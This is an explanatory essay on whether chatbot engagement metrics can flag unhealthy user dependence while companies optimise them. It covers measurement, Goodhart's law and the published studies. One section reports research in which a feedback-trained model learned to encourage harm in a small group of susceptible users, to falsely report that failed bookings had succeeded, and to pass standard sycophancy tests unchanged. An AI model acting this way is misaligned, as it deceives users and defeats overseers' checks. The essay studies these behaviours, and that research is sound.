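# Engagement metrics as warning signs of unhealthy dependence when companies also optimize them

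## What engagement data records and what dependence means

Engagement telemetry is a digital product's automatic record of how people use it, such as how long they stay, how often they come back and how many messages they send. Companies that run chatbots, social networks and games use these records to change their products, usually to increase use. The same records might also give early warning that someone is becoming dependent on the product, meaning that they need it in a way that is hard to control, distressing to interrupt, or harmful to the rest of their life. Whether the records can serve both purposes depends first on what they contain.

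If a person talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening, the log holds start and end times, a message count and perhaps a few thumbs-up ratings. The same log could belong to a novelist trying out dialogue, a lonely widower who finds the conversation comforting, or a student who has resolved every night for a month to stop after ten minutes. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise notes that people with similar amounts of use can be using the AI for casual enjoyment, for extra reassurance, or as a central way to manage their emotions.

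Reading the conversations is of limited help, because a novelist's transcript may be full of a character's despair. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chat histories donated by users of the companion chatbot services Character.AI and Replika. The researchers had to sort the transcripts by hand to exclude 41 of 155 as pure role-played storytelling, which need not reflect the user's own state of mind.

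### How the signals are computed

Session length is the time from the start to the end of one continuous period of use. A product rarely observes the end, because people often leave the window open when they stop, so analysts pick a cut-off. Thirty minutes without activity is a common choice; ten minutes would split some long sessions into several short ones. In text chat, the time within a session is also partly guesswork. Two linked papers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), measure use by duration rather than message count. They do so because a person typing may put several questions into one message, while a person speaking asks them one at a time. But the researchers had to estimate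 text durations from the messages exchanged, and a gap between messages could mean that someone was rereading an answer or had stepped away.

Return frequency is usually a count of active days per week or month. For a whole product, analysts often divide the average number of daily users by the number of monthly users. A ratio of 0.5 means the average monthly user appeared on 15 days out of 30, which could happen if everyone came every other day or if half came daily and half almost never. People who have quit are soon missing from both numbers. The count also doesn't record why someone visited, which may be because of a craving, a notification or a deadline at work.

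A sentiment signal is an estimate of a user's feeling or approval, taken from ratings or from automatic analysis of the messages. Phang and colleagues built 25 classifiers, each a written instruction to a language model. Five broad ones check a conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, poor self-esteem and possible dependence. If a relevant one is triggered, narrower ones check for details such as whether the user is seeking support or whether the assistant used a pet name. In the standard version, a single flagged message marks the whole conversation, and the paper acknowledges that this biases the method towards false positives in long chats. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *p* of messages, independently each time, the chance of a false mark on a conversation of *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is about 10% for ten messages and 87% for two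 hundred. A crude sentiment signal can therefore rise with session length when the user's feelings haven't changed, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this. Some of the classifiers also analyse the chatbot's messages, so a warmer chatbot raises the score by itself.

Companies want engagement metrics to rise because they are closely tied to revenue. A social network can show more advertisements when people spend more time on it, and a chatbot company loses fewer subscriptions when its customers return daily. The metrics can also be defended, since people mostly come back to things they find useful. But some designs try to keep users by means other than usefulness. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the dialogue that Character.AI showed to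 people deleting their accounts, which listed "the love that we shared" among the things they would lose.

### Heavy use, dependence and clinical addiction

Heavy use means use far above the average, whether or not it is harmful, so who counts as a heavy user depends on the comparison group. Phang and colleagues defined "power users" as anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages on any day, and those users stayed in the group afterwards. This rule labels people as heavy users regardless of how well they are doing. In the four-week experiment that Fang and colleagues describe, the heaviest of 981 participants averaged under 28 minutes a day, so someone who averages three hours is far outside the range they observed. They also cite research on online games in which intensely involved players did better psychologically than lonely players who played casually, and conclude that high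 use alone cannot explain outcomes.

Dependence can also exist at modest levels of use. A person may spend only twenty minutes a day with a chatbot but be unable to make a decision or fall asleep without it, and ranking users by hours will not reveal that problem. Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025) treats emotional attachment as unproblematic in itself, though attachment leaves users open to certain risks. The article uses the term "dysfunctional emotional dependence" only for people who keep using an app after interactions that harm their mental health.

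Clinical addiction is narrower still, and no such diagnosis exists for chatbots. The nearest models are the gaming diagnoses that Shen and colleagues describe. For Internet Gaming Disorder, the American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, requires five of these nine criteria within twelve months: preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance, loss of control, loss of other interests, continuing despite known problems, deceiving others about the amount of play, escapism, and functional loss (such as a damaged job or relationship). The World Health Organization's ICD-11 requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continuation despite negative consequences, typically over a year. Neither manual sets a threshold in hours. Of the nine DSM-5 criteria, tolerance is the easiest to see in a usage log, where it appears as rising use. Loss of control might show up as accounts deleted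 and reopened, but logs record almost nothing about the other seven.

### The questionnaires

Researchers therefore survey people. The table lists the four scales that Fang and colleagues used, two of which were reworded or chosen to refer to a chatbot.

| What it measures | Questionnaire | Sample item | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | "I lack companionship." | 1 (never) to 4 (often) |
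| Contact with people | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | Number of friends seen or heard from in the past week | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) |
| Emotional dependence | Craving items of the Affective Dependence Scale, 5 items | "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success." | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) |

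Most people score near the bottom of the dependence and problematic-use scales. After one week, participants averaged 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, so a change confined to a few badly affected people barely moves the mean. Any correlation between problematic-use scores and logged time is also partly built in, because the scale's items include spending progressively more time on the chatbot and devoting excessive time to it despite problems. The dependence items never mention time, so comparing them with the log is a cleaner test.

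Self-report also has limits. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behavior in their conversation logs, while 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The students may have misjudged their own use, or whoever labelled the logs may have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship, and the two figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

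### The dispute over chatbot addiction

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound construct. Shen and colleagues, who disagree with the critics, describe the critics' argument as being that there is too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or impaired functioning. Problems with how dependence is measured give the critics some support. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that researchers either adapt scales for dependence on social media, smartphones or the internet, or write their own, and that some of the scales they write may conflate emotional dependence with functional dependence (needing the chatbot to get work done). The studies are also weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement,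 and reported findings*, gathered 51 records, of which 22 reported original data, and rated 16 of those 22 as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and graded the records alone and without a reproducible search.

Scholars also disagree about whether "attachment" is the right word for people's bonds with chatbots. *Human-AI attachment* explains that in the classical theory, an attachment figure is a safe haven in distress and a secure base for exploring the world, and the attached person seeks closeness to the figure and suffers on separation. Some scholars complain that chatbot research uses the term far more loosely. Others think it fits, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents attachment theory as a clear framework for how these bonds form. The answer matters less for early warning than it might seem, because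 even a true attachment to a chatbot would not by itself be a disorder, just as a child's attachment to a parent is not.

The case for something like addiction rests mainly on users' own accounts. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums and compared them with the six components of behavioral addiction proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths: salience (the activity dominates one's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. They found matching symptoms, including conflict and relapse, and sorted the cases into "Escapist Roleplay", "Pseudosocial Companion" and "Epistemic Rabbit Hole" types. They attribute this to chatbots giving people exactly what they want for almost no effort, and UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) adds that chatbot design could be partly to blame. The researchers found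 the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so the accounts are good evidence that such experiences exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the same six components to interactions extracted from 248,830 Reddit posts, inferring the signs from the text without any clinical diagnosis. Accounts of AI romantic partners most often showed mood modification (38%). Disruption of daily life was more typical of chatbots in the role of coach (25%) or guardian (19%), so romance may not be the main danger. The findings also suggest that the components should not carry equal weight. Mood modification can be as harmless as playing a favourite record, while conflict and failed attempts to stop are much harder to explain as harmless.

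Distress when a service is interrupted is harder to interpret. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described grief, anger and a sense of loss, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal. But people also grieve when a pet dies, and that grief does not mean they were addicted. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* leaves open whether trouble adapting to the loss of a chatbot or feature adds useful information beyond showing an understandable response to it.

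The evidence so far suggests that some people lose control of their chatbot use and are harmed by it, but nobody has established that they share a distinct disorder. An early-warning system needs some way to detect the loss of control and the resulting harm, but it does not need a diagnosis.

### Wanting, liking and early warning

Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually occur together but can separate. Rats that have lost nearly all their brain dopamine stop seeking food, yet their faces still show pleasure when sugar touches their tongues. In addiction, by contrast, craving can persist or grow as enjoyment fades. Visits and session length are closer to measures of wanting, and ratings are closer to measures of liking. If a user's visits rise while their ratings fall, they may want the tool without liking it,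 or their employer may have made it compulsory.

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the harm it is meant to predict. Identifying one requires measuring the same people repeatedly, because a single survey cannot show whether heavy use came before the trouble or after it. There is weak evidence that the trouble may come first. In Phang and colleagues' data, participants who began with less social contact went on to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09).

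Even a signal with the right timing misclassifies some people. Sensitivity is the share of dependent people it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are dependent, and it is lower when dependence is rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of a million users are dependent and that a signal has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 8,000 of the 10,000 dependent users and 49,500 of the others, so its positive predictive value is about 14%. In a group where 20% were dependent, the same signal would have a positive predictive value of 80%.

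Nguyen and colleagues distinguish emotional overreliance (compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing ways of leaning on a chatbot) from relational harm, the adverse consequences. In 114 real conversations without role-play, they found behavior related to overreliance in 63.2% (about 72) and observable harm in 10.5% (about 12). Even if all 12 harmful conversations were among the 72, at most one in six conversations flagged for any such behavior would involve observable harm. The true share could be higher if some harm never surfaced in the chat. The paper recommends acting on recurring and compounding patterns rather than isolated signals.

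### Three uses of a harm signal

A harm signal is a measurement that someone uses to infer that a product is harming people. The same signal can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

Flagging individuals is the most demanding use, because each mistake affects a particular person. With a positive predictive value of 14%, six out of seven flagged users are people like the novelist. That many mistakes may be tolerable if a flag leads to a suggestion to take a break, but hardly if it leads to a locked account or a message to a parent.

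Tracking a population only requires estimating how common dependence is and whether it is growing. False alarms do less damage here, as long as their rate holds steady. The flagged share equals prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). In the illustration, that is 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. If dependence doubled to 2%, the flagged share would rise to 6.5%. An analyst who knew the error rates could recover the trend. Without them, the analyst might mistake extra false alarms, caused by a new chatbot personality or an influx of novelists, for a rise in dependence.

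Companies judge a product change with an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users who get the change with others who do not. False alarms common to both groups cancel out, and the difference in flagged shares equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.75. So with enough users, a signal too crude to flag a person can still be enough to detect a harmful release. But Phang and colleagues warn that effects confined to a few people can vanish in a platform-wide average. The false alarms also no longer cancel out when the change alters the measurement itself. For example, a release that makes the chatbot answer faster will shorten everyone's sessions, even those of users who still cannot stop.

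## How optimizing a metric changes what it says about harm

Faster answers shorten sessions without anyone intending it. But when a company deliberately tries to lengthen sessions, hundreds of product changes may push session length up for years, and it may no longer relate to users' welfare as it once did. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, observing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that he meant real patterns rather than coincidences, and that these patterns depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) attributes the popular wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes the target, to Strathern in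 1997.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Campbell's law alongside Goodhart's. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A police department judged by its share of solved crimes can corrupt the number by leaving hard cases unrecorded. It can also corrupt justice by offering burglars lighter sentences if they confess to extra break-ins. With engagement metrics, damage to the process being measured is more serious than damage to the data, because companies that try to increase session length can change how users spend their evenings as well as what the log contains.

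### Four ways a usage metric can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. The simplest is regressional Goodhart. Any imperfect measure contains noise, so selecting for high values also selects for noise. If a company tries forty chatbot greetings and keeps the one with the longest sessions, it has probably kept a good greeting whose result was also inflated by chance, and part of the gain will vanish after release. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to handle, because an analyst who knows how noisy the measure is can use Bayes' rule to lower the estimate in advance.

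Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Someone who opens a language-learning app four days a week is probably getting more from it than someone who opens it two days a week, but someone who opens it forty times a day may be anxious about losing a streak. A measure can also fail to register extreme values. When analysts measure return frequency by counting active days, a person who goes from one visit a day to fifteen still scores 30 out of 30.

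In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between the metric and what it is meant to track. A company may notice that satisfied users come back more often, and start sending everyone a notification each morning. Visits rise but satisfaction doesn't, because the notification acts on visits directly. In the crudest version, the company changes only the metric. It could increase session length, for example, by allowing a longer period of inactivity before it counts a session as over.

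Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* describes how the authorities in French colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. A product team with a bonus tied to return frequency could similarly spread one useful answer over three visits. If a regulator treated sessions longer than two hours as a sign of harm, a company could log everyone out after one hour and fifty-five minutes.

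*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, and that long tails (frequent very large gaps) make trouble more likely. Chatbot use plausibly has long tails, since a few people can spend most of their waking hours on it. If those hours are largely compulsive, a company could raise its average session length substantially by creating a few more such users.

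### A user with two minds

Any of this can happen even if a company isn't greedy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy but which can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who emptied it hoped the host would take it away.

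In the model, a user consumes items, such as videos or chatbot replies, one after another. The user's reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just finished. With probability *p*, which the paper calls "moreishness", that item is gripping enough that the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop.

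A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* on each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to grip. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W*. Adding the parts gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

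The reflective self knows the expected benefit and refuses to visit if it is negative. The table shows some cases with *W* = 1.

| Product | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More gripping | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| More gripping still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| As gripping as the user will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
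| Beyond that point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer, less value per item | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 10 | 4 |

If a platform steadily increased its product's "moreishness", making it harder to stop using, each A/B test would succeed until the user abruptly quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. But a product that holds people's interest for longer can also produce ten-item sessions, with a net benefit of ten, so session length alone cannot show whether the user benefits.

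The last row involves no impulsive behavior. The user stays longer and gains less than at the start because each item is worth less, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. A chatbot that gives advice in small portions would have the same effect. The paper proves that whenever the most engaging product is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or hold interest for longer while giving less value per item. But if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. Moreishness may also accompany real enjoyment, in which case engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge.

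A platform can look for the difference outside the session log by asking people how long they had wanted to stay. How far the session ran past that point estimates *p*/(1 − *p*). For the two products with ten-item sessions and *v* = 2, this excess is five items in one case and none in the other. The platform could also suggest a break and see who leaves. People who are still interested will carry on, while those staying only on impulse tend to leave.

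The model's central assumption is that people's judgment on reflection is the right measure of whether their use was good for them. But a tired person who watches one more video may simply be resting, whatever they say about it the next morning. The model also keeps people's tastes fixed, so it leaves out habit formation. It therefore describes overuse better than dependence, in which past use changes what a person wants later.

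### Can the log still find the people who are harmed?

Engagement can rise while welfare falls, but whether usage data can identify the people affected is a separate question. Suppose recorded weekly time is the sum of useful time *U* and compulsive time *C*, which are independent and have standard deviations of 2 hours and 1 hour, respectively. The correlation between recorded time and compulsive time is then the standard deviation of *C* divided by that of the total, or 1/√(2² + 1²) ≈ 0.45.

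If the growth team then makes the product harder to put down, both the average and the spread of *C* increase, because some users are more prone to compulsion than others. If the spread reaches 2 hours, the correlation between *C* and recorded time rises to 2/√8 = 0.71. With bell-shaped distributions, the 5% of users with the most recorded time now have about 2.9 hours more compulsive time than average, up from 0.9. Recorded time has become better at identifying harmed users, while the company's dashboard shows the higher usage as a success.

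Then someone tells the company to reduce the number of long sessions because they indicate harm. The company can't label individual minutes as compulsive, but it can stop counting the kinds of use in which such minutes cluster, such as use after midnight or after dismissing a break reminder. If only a quarter of *C* is still logged, the correlation falls to 0.24 and the heaviest recorded users have only 1.0 hour more compulsive time than average, even though nobody's compulsive time has changed.

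| What happened | Spread of *U* | Spread of *C* | Recorded time | Correlation with *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any optimization | 2 | 1 | *U* + *C* | 0.45 |
| Growth work adds compulsive time | 2 | 2 | *U* + *C* | 0.71 |
| Company then records a quarter of it | 2 | 2 | *U* + *C*/4 | 0.24 |
| Company instead cuts it to a quarter | 2 | 0.5 | *U* + *C* | 0.24 |
| Growth work adds useful time instead | 4 | 1 | *U* + *C* | 0.24 |

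A company that pursues longer sessions benefits from the compulsive hours in its log, so it has little reason to hide them. A company that has to bring down a harm measure can reduce compulsion or record less, and recording less costs no revenue. As the third and fourth rows show, a company that cheats this way would have the same log as an honest one, down to the individual user, so an outside observer would need evidence from another source to tell them apart.

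The popular version of Goodhart's law is therefore too sweeping for engagement telemetry. A metric that a company pushes upward may remain a usable signal of harm, or even become a better one, but this depends on several assumptions. Growth work has to add more compulsive time for some users than for others. If it gave every user one extra compulsive hour a week, the correlation would stay at 0.45 although everyone was worse off. The added time also has to be mainly compulsive, because extra variation in useful time, or in autoplay that nobody is watching, would lower the correlation.

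The results also depend on assuming that useful and compulsive time are independent. Because a day has only so many hours, compulsive time may crowd out useful time. If the correlation between them is −0.5, recorded time is initially uncorrelated with compulsive time, and the correlation rises to only 0.5 after the growth work. The fall to 0.24 depends on selective recording, since leaving out three quarters of *all* time would shrink the company's numbers without changing the correlation. The example also treats compulsive hours as the harm itself, so it leaves out dependence at modest levels of use.

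### Training a chatbot on approval

Chatbot developers can automate much of this optimization by training the model directly on sentiment signals such as thumbs-up ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an early simulation of what might follow, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they collected conversations, picked out those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model on them.

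The simulated users rewarded bad behavior in ways that real people sometimes might. In therapy-style chats, they were tempted by drugs or violence and liked being encouraged. In booking chats, they disliked hearing that a booking had failed and could not see the error themselves. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the therapy users and telling the booking users that their failed bookings had gone through.

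The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and did not reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2% and treat everyone else appropriately, because that earned the most approval. It still targeted susceptible users when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model, so a company watching overall scores would not have noticed the harm.

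One attempted remedy, mixing in safety examples, had little effect even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking chats, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of their trips. As in the correlation example, optimizing against a detector led to harm that the detector missed.

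Williams and colleagues had no real users, so the main question about their result is whether real people would supply such exploitable ratings. Later evidence is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's researchers tried a version of the method on the public. They trained models to earn Love reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. In an A/B test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

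Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and that model also learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, while follow-up questions fell by about half. Training on approval can thus work against longer sessions, which is a reason not to treat engagement as a single quantity. Han and colleagues do not describe manipulation of vulnerable users, but they compared averages and use cases, so they could have missed a change confined to 2% of users. OpenAI also had trouble with training on approval in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too flattering.

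*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, provides better evidence on the ratings themselves. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or scripting every message to a partner. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Ratings fell well below the baseline when the conversation showed that a user had already acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings stayed above the baseline when a user had come to believe something false, probably because the user didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

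So real users do reward some harmful replies, as the simulation assumed. But the same study weakens the next step of the argument. The researchers used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained this model for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more replies neither substantially raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers. Combining several training goals may therefore weaken the incentive that user ratings alone create, though it did not remove the behavior in this test.

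*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt, about relying on simulated users. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries compared chatbots without knowing which was which. They preferred the versions trained on human preferences, which were also more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. That supports the general worry. However, when GPT-4o simulated the same participants, it reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted individual judgments poorly. The simulated users also chose different topics and were far more alike than the real ones. Simulation looks weakest at capturing differences between users, which the 2% result depends on.

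Susceptible users need not be foolish. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. Across 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy, more sycophancy led to more catastrophic spirals into false belief. The user is a mathematical model, but the result suggests that screening for gullible people would miss some of those at risk.

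### Will harmed users leave?

Defenders of engagement metrics can reply that all these examples cover too short a period. A product that makes people miserable will lose them, so a company that optimizes for retention over months has a reason to treat its users well. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models this. In its model, a user returns more often when the benefit of the last item exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often when it falls short. If it keeps falling short, the user eventually leaves. Interest also declines with extended use, so a platform that optimizes over a long enough period does better by sometimes suggesting a break.

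When Facebook tested sending fewer notifications, a long trial gave a different result from a short one. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend counting how many people visit as well as how long they stay, because longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the product is hard to stop using but has little value.

But the possibility that users will leave protects them very little. In the first table, the person with eight-item sessions has lost three fifths of the original benefit and still visits. People with poor alternatives will put up with more. If *W* is 0.5 instead of 1, as it might be for someone with little else to do in the evening, the person keeps visiting until sessions reach 20 items instead of quitting at ten. If someone loses friends or a job because of heavy use, their alternatives get worse, so the harm makes them less likely to leave.

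The argument also depends on people choosing to visit after reflection, which is doubtful for those who repeatedly delete and reinstall an app. For a dependent person, returning is part of the problem. Notifications and shared links can also draw people in before they have thought about whether to visit.

Other users stay because they see nothing wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated continued to believe them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The pattern was similar after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. Such messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed may prompt them, but the correlation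 is not evidence that these conversations drive users away.

Even when harmed users do leave, a company may not notice. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between days 8 and 14 after their first day, whereas the diagnostic criteria for gaming disorders cover about a year of behavior. They also caution that very long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. And harmed users may be too few for their departure to lower overall retention. Suppose that 1% of users are dependent, and a new feature drives half of them away but keeps 1% of the other users from leaving. Retention would rise by about half a percentage point, and the company would keep the feature.

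## Usage logs compared with what chatbot users report

Companies can miss harmed users if they look only at retention figures, but they also have far more detailed records and can ask users how they are doing. The largest published comparison of such records with users' own reports is the half of OpenAI and MIT's project conducted on ChatGPT itself. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automatic classifications on more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 responses to a short survey. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk with ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to lead to more emotional use than typing.

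### What OpenAI found in its logs

The study compared its "power users", the heaviest senders of voice messages, with a random sample of voice mode users. The two groups gave broadly similar survey answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed. Their conversations differed more, with power users triggering every classifier more often and a few, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

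Heavy use was associated with emotional conversations, but only weakly with what users reported about themselves. People may not notice how they talk to a chatbot. The survey also appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it may have missed some of the most relevant users, such as those who used voice mode when it was available only on phones.

Each classifier uses a language model that outputs yes, no or unsure. One classifier checks whether the user shows distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and another checks whether the user prefers it to people for emotional discussions. The model is instructed to ignore any fiction that the user wants help writing. If the broad classifiers miss a conversation, it also counts as free of the narrower signs. OpenAI checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples. To protect privacy, nobody read the users' conversations, so the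 researchers couldn't check the labels by reading the flagged ones.

The researchers could compare the classifier labels with survey answers for only about 400 people, who mostly wrote or spoke English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend more often triggered both the broad classifiers and the narrower ones for affection, seeking support and treating the chatbot as human. This is reasonable evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognize. But comparing group averages does not measure the classifiers' sensitivity or specificity, and considering a chatbot a friend is not the same as depending on it.

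The build-up of false alarms in long conversations affected the main platform analysis less, because there the researchers had the language model judge each conversation as a whole. Errors on single messages did not simply add up, although a longer text still contains more that could mislead the model. For the transcripts from their experiment, where the classifiers did go message by message, they tested a correction. If *m* of a conversation's *N* messages trigger a classifier, and a standard conversation has *K* messages, then

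adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The score is the chance that *K* messages drawn at random would include at least one that triggered the classifier. With *K* set at 10, two stray alarms in a 200-message conversation count as 0.10 instead of 1, while 100 alarms still count as almost exactly 1. After the correction, heavier users still scored higher than lighter ones, but by less, so length explains some of the pattern and not all of it. The correction also has a cost. If a user says once in 200 messages, and means it, that they can't cope without the chatbot, the conversation scores only 0.05.

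### Why a few users account for most of the cues

The researchers also looked at about 6,000 power users whose conversations were mostly in English. Most classifiers almost never triggered for the typical user, often in less than 1% of conversations. Among the top tenth of users, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. If the top tenth averaged 20%, everyone else averaged 1%, and all users had the same number of conversations, the top tenth would account for 69% of the conversations with the cue. So the concentration isn't only due to some people talking more, though that would increase it.

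This is probably partly because people who want emotional exchanges seek them out. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the experimental half of the project, they found no clear evidence that voice increased the cues that the classifiers detect. Some classifiers also count the chatbot's replies, which are likely to be affectionate when the user is.

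The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top users are not necessarily one fixed group of dependent people. Those who hear the most pet names may not be those who seek the most support. Everyone in the ranking was already an unusually heavy user of voice mode.

### Intensity and purpose on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them also donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. The survey measured intensity of use with seven questions. One asked about daily time, another about the number of chatbots the person could confide in, and the other five about attitudes and routines, such as whether the person was proud to use chatbots. This measure is broader than anything in a log, although the researchers got much the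 same results when they separated behavior from attitudes.

More intense users reported higher well-being, contrary to the premise of an alarm based on hours of use. People who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the researchers describe this gap as wider among intense users. Each additional unit of intensity was associated with a 0.30 higher well-being score for people with other purposes, but with practically no difference for companionship users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The wider gap therefore reflects higher scores among the other intense users and doesn't necessarily mean that heavy companionship use is especially harmful.

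The donated chats allow a test closer to one a company could run. People with a larger share of sessions involving companionship had lower well-being (coefficient −0.27), while intensity of use had no clear relation to well-being (−0.08). These results, from 237 people, suggest that the content of chats is a better signal of harm than their volume.

It also requires a reliable way to recognize companionship in a transcript. The researchers found emotional and social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, summarizes some of these sessions. In one, the user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict. The user may need support, but the request reads more like something a character in a fantasy story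 would say.

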